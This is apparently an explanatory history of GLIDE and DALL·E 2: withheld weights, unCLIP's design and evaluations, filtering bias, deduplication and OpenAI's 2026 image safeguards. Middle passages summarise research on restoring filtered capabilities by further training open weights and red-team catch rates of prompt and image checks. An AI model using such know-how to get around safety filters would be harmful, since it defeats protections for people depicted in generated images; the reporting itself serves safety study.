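In February 2022, about two months after the paper, Mullis (2022, *LAIONIDE*) released a version of GLIDE (filtered) trained further on broader data. More versions followed under the name of LAION, an organisation that builds open image datasets, using computing power donated by the start-up Stability AI. LAION ran its own filter for sexual content. People reappeared in *laionide-v4*, which Mullis, writing as afiaka87, describes as GLIDE with humans.

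In 2022, OpenAI said of DALL·E 2's training data that it preferred to filter out too much, because it could always teach a model new things later, whereas making a model forget is much harder. That is a good reason for strict filtering when the developer keeps the weights, but once the weights are public, anyone can teach the model new things. The released model's small size was a more lasting safeguard than the filtering. Further training does not add parameters, so the Laionide models remained about a twelfth the size of the full base model.

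The weights of Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022, eight months after the GLIDE paper. Stability AI had started with hosted access and planned to give the weights to approved applicants first, but someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted release. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew consider Stable Diffusion comparable to DALL·E 2. They report that people soon used it to make realistic pornography, and that Reddit banned several forums for AI-generated pornography under its rules on non-consensual intimate images.

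Withholding GLIDE arguably achieved very little, since within a year others had built a powerful image generator without OpenAI's weights. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue that publishing a model's training details cancels out every other restriction on access, because it lets others replicate the model. Their criticism was about DALL·E 2, but OpenAI had described GLIDE in similar detail.

The same three authors also give the best argument for the opposite reading. They write that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but that a delay gives regulation and safety research a better chance of keeping up. If OpenAI had published the full model in December 2021, a strong generator that could draw people would have been publicly available eight months sooner. The decision also fitted a growing practice. OpenAI restricted access to DALL·E 2, and Google released neither the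 weights of Imagen nor a public service for it. Solaiman records a sharp rise in closed systems after 2021 but traces the trend back to GPT-2, so GLIDE strengthened the practice more than it created it.

The argument that withholding the model gained time is sound, but the benefit of those eight months depends on how people used them. During GPT-2's staged release, outside partners studied how people might misuse the model. OpenAI announced no such programme for GLIDE, but it did reuse the filtering method for DALL·E 2, which was a modest but real benefit.

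### Whether filtering protects open models

Researchers have since tested how well filtering training data holds up after a model is released, mostly with language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training, and their other abilities did not decline. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and the team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much for a determined adversary.

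Two studies from 2026 had similar results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words or pieces of words, whereas earlier work had discarded whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The paper warns that this trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a skill from the few examples that filtering misses. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and suppressed medical knowledge during training. An outsider would need over 20 times as much medical text to bring the resulting one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one as to do the same for a model that was only filtered.

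Filtering has also failed in some cases. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, who cite the GLIDE paper among the works that treat filtering as a key safety measure, conclude that it works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not work well against general tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers of open biology models still rely on it. For example, the training data for the DNA model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes.

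The evidence closest to GLIDE's case is the least encouraging about filtering. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed images of children from the training data of image generators, then tested the models using a harmless stand-in for abusive images. They concluded that current filters give limited protection when a model's weights are private and none when they are public. They accept that removing all people, as OpenAI did, seems enough to stop misuse by prompting alone, but object that it leaves a far less general model than any in commercial use.

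It is not settled why filtering should hold up better for biology than for pictures of people. A likely reason is that an outsider can more easily replace the removed photographs, since pictures of people are free and widely available. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the main obstacle for anyone trying to restore dangerous biological knowledge, and note that the harmless research dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

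## What DALL·E 2 took from GLIDE and what it changed

OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 in April 2022, four months after the GLIDE paper. Its design, known as unCLIP, keeps GLIDE's image network but adds a stage before it that generates a CLIP embedding for the image to be produced. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal et al., 2022) describes the research version. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on GLIDE.

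### From caption to embedding to picture

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into an embedding. unCLIP goes the other way, hence the name. It needs two networks, a prior and a decoder. With y for the caption, z for the image embedding and x for the picture,

P(x | y) = P(z | y) · P(x | z, y)

The prior supplies the first factor and the decoder supplies the second. This split is exact in principle because each picture has only one embedding, which makes the probability of a picture equal to the joint probability of the picture and its embedding.

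The prior is a transformer with about a billion parameters. It receives the caption and CLIP's embedding of the caption, and runs diffusion on an image embedding instead of on pixels. It starts from random numbers and produces a finished embedding in 64 steps. At each step it predicts the clean embedding directly, which worked better than predicting the noise. The system generates two embeddings for each caption and keeps the one that better matches the caption's embedding. Ramesh and colleagues also tried an autoregressive prior, which predicts the embedding piece by piece, as DALL·E did with image codes. The diffusion prior produced better pictures with less training computation.

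The decoder then draws a 64×64 picture. It has the architecture of GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter base model, modified to accept the embedding. It adds the embedding to the vector that represents the current denoising step, and also converts it into four extra tokens, which join the caption's token vectors in the attention layers. Like GLIDE, the decoder uses classifier-free guidance. To train it for this, the team blanked out the embedding 10% of the time and the caption half the time.

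Two upsamplers enlarge the picture, first to 256×256 and then to 1024×1024, which is sixteen times as many pixels as GLIDE produced. They do not use the caption, because the team found no benefit from it, and they run without guidance.

| Stage | GLIDE (full model) | unCLIP (research version) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption to image embedding | None | Prior, 1 billion parameters |
| 64×64 picture | 3.5 billion parameters | Same architecture, plus inputs for the embedding |
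| Enlargement | One upsampler, 1.5 billion parameters, to 256×256 | Two upsamplers, 700 million and 300 million parameters, to 1024×1024 |

DALL·E 2 can generate images without the prior, because CLIP puts captions and pictures in the same space and the decoder can take a caption's embedding in place of a picture's. The images are reasonable, but in a test with small models their FID was 16.55, compared with 7.99 for the complete system. A decoder trained on caption embeddings from the start had an FID of 9.16. People preferred the complete system to that decoder 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% for matching the caption, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points.

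OpenAI put a different model online from the one in these experiments. Ramesh and colleagues describe a production version of similar size, with a modified architecture, longer training and a larger dataset that OpenAI had filtered for safety and visual appeal. It could also do inpainting. The research version is a fairer test of the new design because OpenAI trained its prior, decoder and upsamplers on the same 250 million or so image-text pairs as GLIDE. The match is imperfect because unCLIP's CLIP model was trained on about 650 million images.

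### GLIDE against unCLIP

Ramesh and colleagues reused the GLIDE paper's method of asking people to choose between two pictures. They also added a test of diversity, in which people saw a grid of sixteen pictures from each model, all for the same COCO caption, and chose the more varied grid. The table shows how often people chose unCLIP over GLIDE, with 95% margins of error.

| Test | Diffusion prior | Autoregressive prior |
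|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 47.1% ± 3.1 |
| Caption similarity | 45.3% ± 3.0 | 41.1% ± 3.0 |
| Diversity | 70.5% ± 2.8 | 62.6% ± 3.0 |

When unCLIP used the diffusion prior, its photorealism result against GLIDE was too close to an even split to show a winner. GLIDE matched captions better by a small but statistically significant margin, while unCLIP's pictures were much more varied. unCLIP also had the better FID on COCO, 10.39 against 12.24, which is expected because FID penalises a lack of variety.

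Weaker guidance might have made GLIDE's images as varied as unCLIP's, with some loss of realism. To check, the team repeated the comparison at several guidance scales. At a scale of 2.0, GLIDE nearly matched unCLIP on photorealism and on how well its images fit their captions, but the images were still less varied.

OpenAI built both models and ran the tests, as it had when it compared GLIDE with DALL·E. It also chose each model's settings with an automatic scorer, trained on 15,000 of its evaluators' earlier choices to predict which picture people would prefer. OpenAI used the scorer as a proxy for judgements of photorealism, so other settings might have given different results for diversity and for how well pictures matched their captions.

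### Why strong guidance affects them differently

In GLIDE, a single guided process determines everything about a picture, including the camera angle, the colours and the size of the objects. Stronger guidance makes weaker matches to the caption rarer, so the pictures converge on the most typical one.

Suppose side views of a vase and views from above are equally common among pictures in general, but the caption is 1.5 times as probable for a side view. Without guidance, 60% of the generated pictures show the side view. A guidance scale of 3 raises the odds of a side view to 1.5³ to 1, or 77%.

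In unCLIP, the prior generates the embedding before the decoder starts. If the embedding fixes the view and 60% of embeddings specify a side view, guiding the decoder leaves that share at 60%. Guidance only makes each picture match its own embedding more closely. Ramesh and colleagues saw this with a caption asking for a green vase of red roses on a table. As they raised the guidance scale, GLIDE's pictures became more alike, while unCLIP's kept their different compositions and gained more realistic light and shadows.

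### The red cube and the blue cube

The embedding also had a drawback. Given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", unCLIP was worse than GLIDE at giving each cube the right colour. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that a CLIP embedding does not explicitly record which attribute belongs to which object. CLIP's training gives this idea some support, because a training batch will rarely contain a second caption that differs only in which cube is red. Detecting red, blue and cubes is therefore usually enough to match the image to its caption.

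GLIDE's image network received a vector for every token, so the caption did not have to pass through a CLIP embedding. The unCLIP decoder kept this connection, and the team had hoped it would help with captions that assign colours or sizes to particular objects, but it made little difference. In another test, they encoded pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them from the embeddings. The redrawn pictures often mixed up objects and their colours or sizes. This test did not use the prior, so the prior cannot be the only source of the errors.

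unCLIP also struggled to write legible words, as with "A sign that says deep learning". The embedding may not store spelling precisely, and cutting captions into tokens hides the spelling of words from the model as well.

In return, the embedding allowed new kinds of editing. The decoder can turn a picture's embedding into many variations that keep the subject and style but change the details. It can also decode a blend of two pictures' embeddings into a picture that combines features of both. To turn a lion into a cub, the system takes the difference between the text embeddings of "a photo of an adult lion" and "a photo of lion cub", moves the picture's embedding part of the way in that direction and decodes the result.

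The research version of DALL·E 2 improved on GLIDE in variety, resolution and editing, but not in realism or in following captions. Users may have seen a larger improvement because the production version was trained for longer and on a larger dataset, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test that version against GLIDE.

### What GLIDE revealed about filtering

OpenAI also used GLIDE to test DALL·E 2's safety measures. For DALL·E 2, it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data but did not remove all images of people, which it had done for GLIDE (filtered). The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless images caught by mistake. To measure the effect of the filtering, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered.

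The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Either would make the filters remove more images of women than of men.

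OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That shift seems too small to remove almost every woman from pictures of chief executives. Filtering may have removed a larger share of women from certain kinds of picture, or guidance may have amplified the shift, as it amplified the stereotypes of GLIDE (filtered).

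OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving twice as many cats as dogs. Multiplying the training loss by two for every dog photo restores the balance, as if each one appeared twice.

Real images do not fall into two tidy groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate which dataset an image came from, using equal samples from both. The weight of an image is

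w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Dogs make up half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones. For a dog photo, the two probabilities should therefore be 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a weight of 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat photo a weight of 0.75, so a dog photo again counts twice as much as a cat photo.

The classifier had to be fairly crude for this to work. Every photo that passes the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all those photos the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not predict whether the filter would remove a particular image.

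OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, and its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the problem. With the weights applied, the frequency of the first word fell by 1% and that of the second rose by 1%. The method corrects only the bias that filtering adds and was not meant to change the unfiltered model's own tendency to draw chief executives as men.

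### Copies of training images

An image generator can also memorise and reproduce its training pictures, which raises copyright and privacy problems. Nichol and colleagues had checked GLIDE (filtered) for this by generating pictures for 30,000 captions from its training data, using CLIP to measure how close each picture was to the original, and inspecting the closest pairs. They found no faithful copies.

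In a later check, OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 training captions and did find copies of training images, a few hundred among the closest matches. It did not identify the model as GLIDE. This rate was below 1%, but it would have produced more than a hundred copies in the GLIDE check. Both results can be right, since the models may have differed in size and training data. But the GLIDE check covered only the small released model, so it is weak evidence about the full one.

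Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, and all of them had near-duplicates in the training data. The same drawing of a clock might appear with the hands at one o'clock, two o'clock and so on. OpenAI decided to remove near-duplicates, but comparing every image with every other would have meant checking hundreds of quadrillions of pairs, so it sorted the images into clusters and searched only within each one. On a small part of the data, a single sorting into 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs but missed those split between clusters. OpenAI then sorted the images in five different ways and raised the figure to 97%.

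The search removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Some of the discarded images differed from the ones kept in ways that matter, such as the time on the clock, and OpenAI worried that losing them would make the model worse. It trained one model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one, then used the human evaluations from the GLIDE paper to compare them. People slightly preferred the model trained on less data.

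OpenAI then repeated the test for copies on a model trained without the duplicates. It found no copies among 50,000 generated pictures, even when it compared each one with the entire training set. If the inspection missed no copies, the true rate of copying for captions like those tested is below about 0.006%, at 95% confidence. The test did not cover deliberate attempts to extract a particular training image.

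### Access to DALL·E 2

OpenAI never released DALL·E 2's weights, not even for a smaller version like GLIDE (filtered). It offered hosted access and admitted users gradually, starting with a limited number of trusted users in April 2022. By 18 May they had made more than 3 million images, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022), and OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. It launched a beta in July.

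Hosting DALL·E 2 let OpenAI observe how people used it and respond, which it could not do with GLIDE (filtered). During the preview, OpenAI improved its text filters and closed accounts. It flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. These figures exclude any misuse the system missed. OpenAI also asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces. It had tried to make GLIDE (filtered) unable to produce such pictures, but it could let DALL·E 2 draw people and restrict what users did with the results.

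### OpenAI's image models in late 2026

GPT Image, the series that replaced DALL·E, began in March 2025 with the image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) describes that generator as autoregressive, in contrast to DALL·E's diffusion. It predicts an image piece by piece, as the first DALL·E did. The new generator could also put text into images reliably, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports, which unCLIP could not.

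OpenAI released the latest version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. It is available through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and an interface for software developers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with these services. At that rate, it takes less than eight minutes to make 3 million images, the number made in DALL·E 2's first weeks.

OpenAI still filters its training data, but many of its safeguards now run while people use the service. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes how a language model first screens the request. Another model then checks the text and images going into the generator, and later the finished picture, and can block any of them. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The more detailed of the two Images 2.5 models showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of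 these prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) shows why the company checks both prompts and images. In the standard mode, an automated grader found that 685 of 3,112 test images (22.0%) broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, because each caught some that the other missed. In a mode where the model reasons before drawing, 6.7% of the images broke the rules, but the checks caught only 87.5% of the violating images.

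OpenAI uses two marks to show the origin of images that leave its service. One is signed metadata in the C2PA format, which records where an image came from but can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is more likely to survive such changes but carries less information. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public tool that checks for both. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, since someone may have removed the marks. At its launch in May 2026, the tool could not identify images made with other companies' models.
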